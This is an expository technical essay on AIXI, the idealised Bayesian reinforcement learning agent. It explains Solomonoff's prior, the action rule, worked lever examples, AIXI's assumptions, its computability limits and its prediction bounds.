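# AIXI as the ideal against which agents with inaccurate knowledge are measured

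## What is AIXI?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. The agent starts out knowing nothing about its world. It gives some probability to every world that a computer program could simulate, and more to worlds with short programs than to worlds with long ones. It revises these probabilities with each new observation, and at every step it takes the action with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards as well as the next one. AIXI cannot be built, because no computer can carry out the full calculation, which runs over infinitely many programs, but researchers use it as a standard for comparing agents that could exist.

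The comparison matters because every real agent is wrong about something. Its goal may differ a little from the one its designers had in mind, its picture of the world may be inaccurate, or it may care too little about the future. The resulting loss is the difference between what an ideal agent would have obtained and what the limited agent did obtain, so measuring it requires an exact definition of "ideal". With such a definition, one can prove an upper bound on the loss from an error of a given size, rather than merely claim that errors are bad. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves several such bounds for agents defined in much the same mathematical way as AIXI.

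An agent with unlimited computing power may seem a strange yardstick for machines that have little of it. But computing power is not the only thing that real agents lack. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that chess and Go become trivial for an unlimited machine, which can search the whole game tree, while the problem of acting in an unknown environment does not. The agent still has to find out what kind of environment it is in, and it still has to decide how much reward to give up for finding out. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, see a second use: one can estimate what very capable machines will do from below, by extrapolating from present systems, or bound it from above with a theoretical limit. They liken AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not amount to a recipe for building an engine. (Hutter is one of their number,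 so this is partly a defence of his own theory.)

AIXI combines decision theory, in the form Richard Bellman gave it in the 1950s, which covers how to act when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which covers how to predict when they are unknown. Hutter introduced it as AIξ, with the Greek letter xi, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), and was using the present spelling by *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005, and a textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt in 2024. The definition has hardly changed since 2000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, though Leike and Hutter had shown in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015)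 that its behaviour depends on the programming language used to measure program length.

### Actions, percepts and values

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. Informative rewards may be very rare. In chess, the only one comes at the end of the game.

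The history, $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$, is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, including histories that will never occur. An environment gives the probabilities of the next percept for every history and action. The letter $\nu$ stands for any environment and $\mu$ for the true one.

Much of the literature on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error) assumes that the latest percept contains everything the agent needs for its next decision. AIXI's setting is more general, and the whole history can matter. In Leike's example, a shopper in a supermarket cannot see what is missing at home and has to remember it. The setting also does not guarantee that the agent can recover from a mistake, and a robot that has driven off a cliff may not get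 another try.

What should the agent maximise? The sum of all future rewards will not do, because over an endless future it may be infinite. So the agent discounts: it multiplies a reward that lies $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after a given history is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots \;\middle|\; h_{<t} \right].$$

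This value is the expected discounted reward from now on if the agent follows $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, given the history $h_{<t}$. A policy is optimal for $\nu$ if it has the highest possible value after every history.

Since each reward is at most 1, the value can never exceed $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is called the attainable value. It is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A loss of 2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $\gamma$, so Tětek and colleagues advise reading every loss relative to the attainable value. Leike avoids the problem by dividing values by the attainable value, so that they always lie between 0 and 1.

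The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent looks in practice. A fraction $\gamma^k$ of the attainable value lies more than $k$ steps ahead, so 99% of it lies within the next 44 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$ and within the next 459 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$.

### Solomonoff's prior

If the agent knew the true environment, it could in principle compute the best policy and follow it. Because it doesn't, it needs to assign a probability to each environment it might be in before it has any data. Solomonoff's method for assigning these probabilities comes from a thought experiment with a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run every program any other computer can run. The machine reads its program from a tape whose bits are decided by coin flips, and the question is how likely its output is to begin with a given string $x$.

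A particular program of length $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. A program of 10 bits has a chance of 1 in 1,024, one of 20 bits about 1 in a million, and every further bit halves the chance. Solomonoff's prior adds up these chances over all the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The shortest of these programs contributes the most, and its length is close to the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$, which Andrey Kolmogorov introduced independently in 1965. $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the string $x$ and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can print it. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction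 & Intelligence* (2009) gives the relation as $M(x) \approx 2^{-K(x)}$. Both quantities depend on the choice of $U$, which is in effect a choice of programming language, but changing the language shifts $K$ by no more than a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

This formula reflects two old maxims, as both Hutter and Leike point out. William of Ockham is supposed to have preferred the simplest explanation, and the formula gives the shortest programs the most weight. Epicurus taught that we should keep every explanation that fits the facts, and the sum includes every program that produces $x$, however long it is.

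### The universal mixture

Solomonoff's prior is about strings that unfold by themselves. An agent also influences what it sees. Hutter's extension lets the programs read the agent's actions and print percepts in return, so that each program, or each probability distribution that such programs can generate, is a possible environment. The universal mixture $\xi$ is the weighted average of them all:

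$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

The expression $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which $\nu$ assigns no probabilities. The weights $w_\nu$ are the universal prior. Another way to build a universal mixture is to sum $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over all programs $p$ that answer the given actions with the given percepts. Leike and Hutter treat the two constructions as equivalent, although their values need not be equal.

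AIXI's sum over deterministic programs already covers environments that involve chance, because an environment that rolls dice is a mixture of environments in which every roll is fixed in advance.

As percepts come in, the agent shifts its weights by Bayes' rule. After the history $h_{<t}$ the weight of environment $\nu$ is

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w_\nu \, \frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}.$$

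The fraction compares how probable the observed percepts were under $\nu$ with how probable they were on average. An environment that made them more probable than the average gains weight, and the others lose it. If a deterministic program would have produced a different percept even once, the numerator is zero and the program's weight stays zero from then on. A program that includes randomness only loses some weight for an unlikely percept. A prior weight of zero also stays zero whatever the agent observes, so an agent that starts by ruling out the true environment can never learn it. For this reason, the universal prior gives every environment in its class some positive weight.

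### The action rule

AIXI is the optimal policy in the universal mixture. That one sentence is the whole definition, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives it in just this form. It hides a good deal of calculation, though, and Hutter also likes to write the rule out in a single line. The simplest version has a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting:

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \;\ldots\; \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \; \big[\, r_t + \cdots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

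It is easiest to read from the right. Take one complete life, a particular sequence of actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ and percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. The last sum collects every program $p$ that, given these actions, prints exactly these percepts, and adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(p)}$. The result is the probability of that life's percepts under the universal mixture. The percepts up to $e_{t-1}$ are the ones the agent has really received, so a program that contradicts the past appears nowhere in the sum. This is all the learning there is in AIXI. (The formula does not divide by the probability of the past, as Bayes' rule would. That probability is the same for every action the agent can still take, so the division would not change which action comes out best.)

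The square bracket is the total reward from now to the end of a given life. Multiplying this total by the probability and adding up the results over lives gives an expected reward.

The alternating sums and maxima come next. Each $\sum$ averages over the possible percepts, which the agent cannot choose, and each $\max$ selects the best action. They must alternate in order of time because the action at step $t+1$ may depend on what the agent sees at step $t$. A chess program that assumes the best reply to each of its moves searches a similar tree, with an opponent's choice where AIXI has an average. The $\arg\max$ at the far left gives the action $a_t$ at which the maximum occurs. The agent takes that action, receives a real percept, and repeats the whole calculation from the new history.

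AIXI's calculation is very large even in tiny worlds. With two actions, two percepts and ten steps to go, there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible futures, and for each one the agent has to sum over infinitely many programs.

With discounting in place of a fixed lifetime, a step-by-step form is more convenient. Write $\xi(e \mid ha)$ for the probability, under the updated weights, that percept $e$ follows history $h$ and action $a$. The optimal value satisfies

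$$V^*_{\xi}(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid ha)\,\big[\, r + \gamma\, V^*_{\xi}(hae) \,\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward in $e$, and AIXI takes an action that attains the maximum. In words: the best one can do from here is the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the best one can do from wherever that leads. This is Bellman's equation. Leike prefers the step-by-step form for a further reason. He found that the version in Hutter's 2005 book, which unrolls the whole future at once, does not always maximise expected reward, though he regards the repair as a minor technical correction.

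### A box with two levers

Suppose the agent faces a box with a left and a right lever. In each round it pulls one lever and gets a reward of 1 or 0. To keep the sums short, we use only three programs instead of infinitely many.

| Hypothesis | Program length | $2^{-\ell}$ | Starting weight | Weight after left pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: left always pays, right never | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/3 | 0.8 |
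| B: right always pays, left never | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/6 | 0 |
| C: left pays in round 1, right in every later round | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/6 | 0.2 |

The three raw weights add up to 6/32, and dividing each by this total gives the starting weights. (On a real machine A and B would have programs of about the same length. The unequal lengths are there for the example's sake.)

In round 1, the left lever gives a reward under A and C, so its expected reward is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. The right lever gives a reward only under B, so its expected reward is 1/6. The agent also has to consider what it would learn from each pull. In this box, exactly one lever gives a reward in each round, so pulling either lever reveals the same information. The agent therefore chooses the lever with the higher expected immediate reward, which is the left one.

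Pulling left pays, which rules out hypothesis B, because B predicted no payment. A and C both predicted the payment with certainty, so the ratio of their weights stays at four to one. Dividing each weight by their sum, 5/6, gives A a weight of 0.8 and C a weight of 0.2.

In round 2 the expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. Either pull will show whether A or C is true, so the agent will collect 1 every time from round 3 on. With $\gamma = 0.9$ those later rewards are worth 9 in round 2, which makes left worth 9.8 and right 9.2. The agent pulls left again. If left gives 1, A has all the weight and the agent keeps pulling left forever. Otherwise only C remains and the agent switches to right forever.

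The full AIXI would consider many more hypotheses, including programs in which the lever changes in round 3, 40, or 1,000. It would never rule out all of these programs, but their combined weight would shrink as left kept giving rewards.

In this box the agent learns for free. Usually it has to pay for what it learns, and here people who meet AIXI for the first time often look for a term in the formula that rewards curiosity. There is none. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI explores when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later, and only then. A variant of the box shows how this comes about. Let left pay 0.6 in every round, for certain, and let right be a gamble: with probability 0.2 it pays 1 in every round, and otherwise it never pays. Staying with left is worth $0.6/(1-\gamma)$. Trying right once, and going back to left if it fails, is worth

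$$\frac{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Trying the right lever has a higher expected value than staying when $\gamma$ exceeds 5/6. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the values are 6.32 for trying and 6 for staying, so the agent gives up a safe reward of 0.6 for an expected 0.2, because if the right lever turns out to be better, the agent can keep pulling it. At $\gamma = 0.8$ the values are 2.92 and 3, so the agent never tries the right lever. It may then miss a lever that would have given more reward forever, even though its choice is optimal given its beliefs.

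### AIXI and the informed agent

AIXI has unlimited computing power, but it starts out ignorant. In his 2012 survey, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, which would need a teacher at first, as a child does, or it would run out of battery.

Unlike AIXI, the informed agent AIμ knows the true environment $\mu$. It is the optimal policy in $\mu$, and it only has to plan because it has nothing to learn. The equation for its optimal value is the same as AIXI's, except that $\mu$ replaces $\xi$.

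The original lever box puts a price on the difference. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the informed agent pulls the paying lever in every round and collects the full attainable value of 10, whichever hypothesis is true. The learning agent does equally well if A is true. If B is true, its first pull brings nothing and it ends up with 9. If C is true, it goes wrong in round 2, at a discounted cost of 0.9, and ends up with 9.1. Averaged with the starting weights, its loss is

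$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 0.9 \approx 0.32,$$

a little over 3% of the attainable value. No other policy for this box has a lower average loss under these weights, since the learning agent maximises precisely that average. In a single environment another policy can easily do better. An agent that stubbornly pulls the right lever from the start loses nothing if B happens to be true.

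AIXI is the best an agent can do from a given state of ignorance, while AIμ is the best it can do at all. Which is the right standard for a limited agent depends on whether one counts ignorance as a fault. An engineer who wants to know how much her system falls short because it does not know the world has to compare it with AIμ. Measured against AIXI, a system could be far from the best possible result and still appear faultless, provided its ignorance was the kind AIXI assumes.

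Tětek and colleagues work in a notation that has room for both ideals and for many agents besides. They describe what an agent wants and believes by three things, which they call its knowledge and write as $\kappa = (u, \rho, \gamma)$. The first, $u$, is a utility function, which gives every history a score between 0 and 1. The second, $\rho$, is a belief: the probabilities the agent gives to the next percept after each history and action. The third is the discount factor. An agent that optimises perfectly with this knowledge has the value

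$$V^*_{\kappa}(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \rho(e \mid ha)\,\big[\, u(hae) + \gamma\, V^*_{\kappa}(hae) \,\big].$$

This equation uses $u$ where AIXI's has the reward, and $\rho$ where AIXI's has $\xi$. A reward is the special case in which the score is a number the agent reads off its latest percept. In general, the score can depend on the entire history, so an agent might care about whether it has kept a promise it made a hundred steps ago.

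AIXI is then the point (reward, $\xi$, $\gamma$) in a space of triples, and AIμ is the point (reward, $\mu$, $\gamma$). They differ in the middle entry and nowhere else. (To be exact, Tětek and colleagues admit only beliefs that give every percept at least some positive probability. A fully deterministic environment, such as the lever box, lies just outside that set, though beliefs inside it come as close as one likes.)

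Other points in the space are non-ideal agents. One may have the true environment but a slightly wrong utility function, and another may have the right utility function but a discount factor that makes it impatient. Each takes the action that is best by its own triple. To measure an agent's loss, we evaluate its policy again with the correct triple $\kappa^*$ and compare the result with the best value possible under $\kappa^*$. The agent's own evaluation of its policy can differ from the correct one, even in the lever box. Before the first pull, the learning agent estimates its value at about 9.68, but if B is true, the correct value is 9.

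## What does AIXI assume?

The definition of AIXI rests on six assumptions. Some hold for any real machine. Two others, that the agent is separate from its environment and that it has unlimited computing power, are false of every machine that anyone could build.

### The true environment is among the hypotheses

Because Bayes' rule never revives a weight of zero, AIXI's learning depends on realisability, the assumption that the true environment $\mu$ belongs to the class that the universal mixture averages over. If it does, the mixture can never fall far behind the truth:

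$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \;\geq\; w_\mu \, \mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

Leike derives from this inequality that the agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. If $\mu$ is missing from the class, it has no weight $w_\mu$, so the inequality does not apply, and the agent may repeat the same mistake forever.

Suppose a box has two levers. The right lever gives a reward of 0.6 in every round, and the left lever gives 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds. After each round, a lamp shows the left lever's reward for that round, even if the agent pulled the right lever. The agent considers only two hypotheses, which start with equal weight: the left lever gives 1 with probability 0.9 in every round, or with probability 0.1 in every round. In round 1 the agent expects 0.5 from the left lever, so it pulls the right one and gets 0.6. The lamp shows 1, which raises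 the weight of the 0.9 hypothesis to 0.9 and the expected reward from the left lever to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. In round 2 the agent therefore pulls the left lever and gets 0. The lamp shows 0, which returns both weights to one half, so rounds 3 and 4 repeat rounds 1 and 2.

This agent averages 0.3 per round. It would average 0.6 if it ignored the lamp and always pulled right, and 0.8 if it noticed the pattern. More data will not help, since neither hypothesis allows for a lever that alternates.

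AIXI would do well here, because a program that alternates the payments is very short. The size of AIXI's class protects it against such failures, so Leike calls the assumption weak. He adds that quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable as they stand, and that a system of finite volume and energy holds only a finite amount of information. A program could therefore probably simulate the world we live in, although no program can simulate AIXI itself.

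### The goal is a bounded reward from outside

AIXI maximises the number it receives through the reward channel, and Leike sets aside the question of where that number comes from. If the robot in his example can fool the goal-checking module with a photograph of the goal, the formula gives the photograph the same value as the goal. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, similarly assumes that utility functions depend only on perceptions. He is uneasy about this and writes that it is like assuming people care about their perception of their family and friends, not about the family and friends themselves.

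The reward also has to be bounded, or the expected values in the formula may not exist. De Blanc considers an agent that gives every computable environment some positive probability, as AIXI does, but whose utility has no upper limit. If a program can find histories of ever higher utility, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. The agent then cannot rank its actions, however much experience it has.

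Large numbers can have short descriptions. Ten extra bits cut a program's weight to about a thousandth, but they may be enough to turn a reward of a million into a million to the power of a million. De Blanc shows that for infinitely many environments the reward multiplied by the probability is at least 1, so the sum over environments has no finite value.

### The discount weights have a finite sum

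Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a lever that gives a reward of 1 in every round and a lever that does so in every tenth round both have infinite value, so the formula doesn't rank one above the other.

Even when the total reward is finite, there may be no best policy without discounting. For example, suppose the only reward comes from a button that works once, and pressing it in round $k$ gives a reward of 1 with probability $1 - 1/k$. Waiting another round always improves the odds, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected value at the start of pressing in round $k$ is $0.9^{k-1}(1 - 1/k)$. This is highest in round 4, at about 0.547, so the best policy is to press then.

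The weights need not shrink by a constant factor. Leike's results also cover a fixed lifetime, after which nothing counts, and weights such as $1/t^2$, which make the agent look further ahead as it ages. With $1/t^2$, 99% of the weight remaining at step $t$ lies within roughly the next $99t$ steps. Tětek and colleagues allow only a constant factor, which keeps preferences consistent over time. They concede that any discounting fits badly with caring about the distant future, but keep it partly because the alternatives are not well developed.

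### Actions and percepts are finite in number

The action rule takes a maximum, which may not exist when there are infinitely many options. For example, if the agent can name any number below 1 and receives that number as its reward, no action is best because it could always have named a higher number. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that an optimal policy exists in every environment if there are finitely many actions and percepts, rewards are bounded, and the discount sum is finite. Leike relies on this theorem.

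Assuming that actions and percepts come from finite sets is harmless for real machines, since a sensor or a motor command carries only a finite amount of information per step. The assumption also guarantees that AIXI's reward is bounded, because a finite set of percepts contains only finitely many rewards. A utility function over whole histories can be unbounded, because there are infinitely many histories, so Tětek and colleagues have to assume the bound separately.

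### The agent stands outside its environment

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not live inside the game. Such an agent is called dualistic. Each later maximum in the action rule depends on this dualism, since it assumes that the agent will still exist at that step and choose by the same rule. That is accurate enough for a chess program, but a robot can break its own computer by dropping a weight on it, and then nothing takes the maximum. AIXI can expect such an accident to stop its rewards, but it has no hypothesis under which the accident changes its policy.

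### Missing probability and death

Some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. We can add a hypothesis D with such a program, 5 bits long, to the original lever box. Under D, the left lever gives a reward in round 1 and no percept ever follows. After the left lever has given a reward, hypotheses A, C and D remain, with weights of 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. If the agent pulls left again, it assigns probability 4/6 to a reward of 1 (from A) and 1/6 to a reward of 0 (from C). These add up to 5/6 because the other 1/6 is the weight of D, under which there is no next percept.

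A function whose probabilities may fall short in this way is called a semimeasure. Formally, a semimeasure $\nu$ gives the empty string a probability of at most 1 and satisfies

$$\nu(x) \;\geq\; \sum_{a} \nu(xa),$$

so a string $x$ is at least as probable as all its one-symbol continuations together. An ordinary probability measure satisfies both conditions with equality. The universal mixture does not.

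A computer cannot simply exclude the programs that stop producing output, because no algorithm can tell in every case which ones they are. It can approximate Solomonoff's prior from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight once that program has printed the string in question. But Leike shows that if only programs with endless output count, then on at least one universal machine no computer can approximate the result, even if it may keep revising its answer forever.

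Leike and Hutter regard semimeasures as mainly a technical trick, and say that it doesn't matter how one interprets the missing probability. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets it more literally, as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. For an agent that maximises value, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, because missing rewards and zero rewards both add nothing to the sum. In the example, the agent would learn from surviving to round 2, because any percept in that round would rule out D.

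On this reading, the agent's choices can depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.5 in every round and the other ends the environment. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first is worth 5 and the second 0, so the agent stays alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the first lever is worth −5 and the second is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. In an environment that never ends, the same subtraction would lower the value of every policy by 10 and change no decision. *Death and Suicide* proves more generally that the informed agent AIμ seeks death when rewards lie between −1 and 0. So even if Leike and Hutter's theorems don't depend on the interpretation, the convention that rewards lie between 0 and 1 does affect what the agent does.

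Missing probability also explains the flaw that Leike found in the 2005 version of AIXI. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. The first action has the higher expected reward. But the 2005 version counts rewards only if the environment never ends, so it assigns the first action a value of zero and chooses the second.

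### How far is AIXI from computable?

In AIXI's model, the environment waits while the agent calculates. A robot that has to catch a falling cup must calculate while the cup falls, and even a well-chosen action is useless if it comes too late. Even with unlimited time and memory, however, no program can compute AIXI.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, worked out how far out of reach it is. They used the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by how badly they escape computation. Its lowest levels are:

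- $\Delta^0_1$, the computable problems. A program gives the right answer and stops.
- $\Sigma^0_1$, where a program can confirm a "yes" but may wait forever if the answer is "no". The standard example is the halting problem, the question whether a given program ever stops. One can run the program and see, but if it is still running, that proves nothing. ($\Pi^0_1$ is the reverse, where a program can confirm only a "no".)
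- $\Delta^0_2$, the limit computable problems. A program may revise its answer a finite number of times before it settles on the right one, and nobody can tell whether it has settled yet. The halting problem is limit computable: answer "no" at first, and switch to "yes" if the program stops.

Further up, the index counts alternations of "there is" and "for all". A set $A$ is $\Sigma^0_2$ if

$$k \in A \iff \exists k_1\, \forall k_2\; S(k, k_1, k_2)$$

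for some relation $S$ that a program can check. It is $\Pi^0_2$ if the same kind of formula begins with "for all", and $\Delta^0_n$ means both $\Sigma^0_n$ and $\Pi^0_n$. Above $\Delta^0_2$ an ordinary computer cannot even approximate the answer. It would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. Leike and Hutter therefore require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable, because a model beyond that level could not guide practical research.

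A program can compute AIXI's optimal value in the limit, at least in the step-by-step form. Programs can approximate the universal mixture from below, and the value is a ratio of two quantities whose estimates both rise towards their limits as the computation runs. The estimated ratio may go up and down, but it converges to the true value.

Choosing the exact best action is harder, because two actions may have the same value. If their current estimates are 0.70312 and 0.70311, the estimates may separate or converge to the same number, and no finite calculation can determine which. An exact AIXI has to determine whether the values are equal, for instance to apply a rule that prefers the left lever in a tie. This raises the upper bound on its complexity by one level of the hierarchy.

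An ε-optimal policy avoids the problem because it can ignore differences in value smaller than ε. Its value only has to stay within ε of the best possible after every history, so it is enough to approximate each action's value to within ε/2 and take the action with the highest estimate. Leike adds that ε may shrink towards zero over time, at any computable rate, without making the policy harder to compute. In the long run, then, the exact and approximate policies differ very little in value.

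| Agent | Exact | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ, in a computable environment | limit computable ($\Delta^0_2$) | computable ($\Delta^0_1$) |
| AIXI, step-by-step form | at most $\Delta^0_3$; at least as hard as the halting problem | limit computable ($\Delta^0_2$); at least as hard as the halting problem |
| AIXI, 2005 form with endless future | at most $\Delta^0_4$; $\Pi^0_2$-hard | at most $\Delta^0_3$; $\Pi^0_2$-hard |

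"$\Pi^0_2$-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in $\Pi^0_2$, so the agent is not limit computable. The hardness results for AIXI hold for specially built universal machines.

Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI "is not limit computable", but they prove this only for the 2005 form, not for the corrected definition. For the exact step-by-step form, they leave a gap between the two bounds, so it might still be limit computable. Even that would not make the agent practical, because an approximation may take any length of time to become good, and nothing indicates when it has.

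### Why AIXI is not in its own class

The proof that no program computes AIXI also shows where realisability fails. Suppose some program did compute AIXI's policy. Then we could write an environment $\mu$ that runs this program alongside the agent. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows AIXI's policy, and a reward of 1 in every round from the first deviation on. This environment is computable, so it is in AIXI's class and has some starting weight, say one in a million.

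Suppose AIXI acts in $\mu$. It follows its own policy, so it gets 0 in every round, and as it learns to predict that policy's rewards, the value it expects falls towards zero. Because $\mu$ has predicted every percept correctly, its weight never falls below one in a million, so AIXI calculates that deviating has an expected value of at least a millionth of the attainable value. Eventually it expects less than that from its own policy. An optimal agent would then deviate, but AIXI cannot deviate from its own policy. This contradiction shows that the program cannot exist, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

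So an environment that contained an exact AIXI, and always produced a next percept, could not be computable. AIXI's class also includes environments that a program can only approximate from below, but this environment could not be one of them. Because it always produces a next percept, the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to one, so lower bounds on all but one of them give an upper bound on the last. A program that approximates them all from below therefore computes them.

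AIXI's assumption fails when its opponent is another AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter point out that it also fails when AIXI treats its own actions as something to predict.

Enlarging the class of hypotheses can break realisability, as an example from Leike shows. Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, an agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would gain from mutual cooperation. Each agent assumes that the other cooperates until some round $t$ (possibly forever) or until its partner defects, and then defects for good. The best reply to any belief of this kind is a policy of the same kind, so each agent is among the other's hypotheses. If the class also includes tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may fall outside the class, and the agents can no longer count on having the truth among their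 hypotheses. A larger class gives a Bayesian agent more to reason about, and its own policy becomes more complex too.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed a solution in which the environments can consult a specially constructed "reflective" oracle, which puts the agent and environments on the same level of the hierarchy. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, though they consider the agent's unlimited computing power a serious remaining limitation.

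### What two later models change

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) loosens the assumption that nothing can alter the agent. In its model, one part of each action affects the environment, and the other selects the agent's next policy or, in a second version, its next utility function. If only one policy is available, the model reduces to the standard agent. The paper still assumes perfect optimisation, and it replaces learning with perfect knowledge of the environment.

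Tětek and colleagues use this model but drop both assumptions. They add the assumptions that the utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification as such, and that self-modification does not directly affect the agent's environment. They do not add a theory of limited computation. An agent in their model may choose an action slightly worse than the best, with ε limiting how much worse, but the model does not include calculations that run out of time.

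| Assumption | AIXI | Everitt and colleagues | Tětek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| True environment among the hypotheses | Assumed; the agent has to learn which one it is | Replaced by perfect knowledge of the environment | Dropped; the belief may be wrong by a limited amount |
| Bounded reward from outside as the goal | Assumed | Replaced by a utility function over histories, which the agent may be able to change | Replaced by a utility function over histories, bounded between 0 and 1 and possibly inaccurate |
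| Discount weights with a finite sum | Any such weights | Kept; the results do not depend on the particular discounting | Narrowed to a constant factor, which the agent may have wrong |
| Finitely many actions and percepts | Assumed | Kept | Kept |
| Agent outside its environment | Assumed | Loosened; special actions change the agent | Loosened in the same way |
| Free computation | Assumed | Kept | Loosened; choices may be slightly worse than the best, but computation has no explicit cost |
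| Probabilities may sum to less than one | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded; every percept has positive probability, and the total is one |

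## How accurate are AIXI's beliefs, and in what sense is it optimal?

AIXI learns to predict its observations very well if the true environment is among its hypotheses. It is harder to say whether AIXI also acts well, because an agent observes only the results of its own actions and can forever hold false beliefs about actions it doesn't take.

### Solomonoff's bound

Consider prediction alone, without any actions. A sequence of symbols $x_1x_2\ldots$ unfolds according to a true distribution $\mu$, and the universal mixture $\xi$ predicts each symbol from the ones before it. Solomonoff proved in 1978, for sequences of bits, that the total error of these predictions is finite. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, states the result for any finite alphabet:

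$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_{\mu} \sum_{x} \big(\mu(x \mid x_{<t}) - \xi(x \mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \;\leq\; \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu} \;=\; K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

The inner sum adds up the squared differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each possible next symbol. If the shortest description of $\mu$ has 100 bits, the expected total over infinitely many steps is at most 69.3. The predicted probability of a given symbol can therefore be off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 6,930 steps on average, however long the sequence.

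The mixture $\xi$ gives every sequence at least $w_\mu$ times its true probability $\mu$, so $\ln(\mu/\xi)$ never exceeds $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each step, and the expected value of each term is at least the expected squared error at that step. The total expected squared error is therefore at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. The proof doesn't require the symbols to be independent or the pattern to stay the same over time, which is why *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* can use predictions of this kind in worlds where other agents keep changing their behaviour.

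Hutter shows that a slightly weaker bound holds if the class contains a hypothesis close to the truth but not the truth itself. If the total relative entropy between the truth and this hypothesis (the expected logarithm of their ratio) never exceeds a constant $c$, the total error is at most the bound for that hypothesis plus $c$. In the earlier box with the alternating lever, neither hypothesis was close in this sense, because the relative entropy grew with every round.

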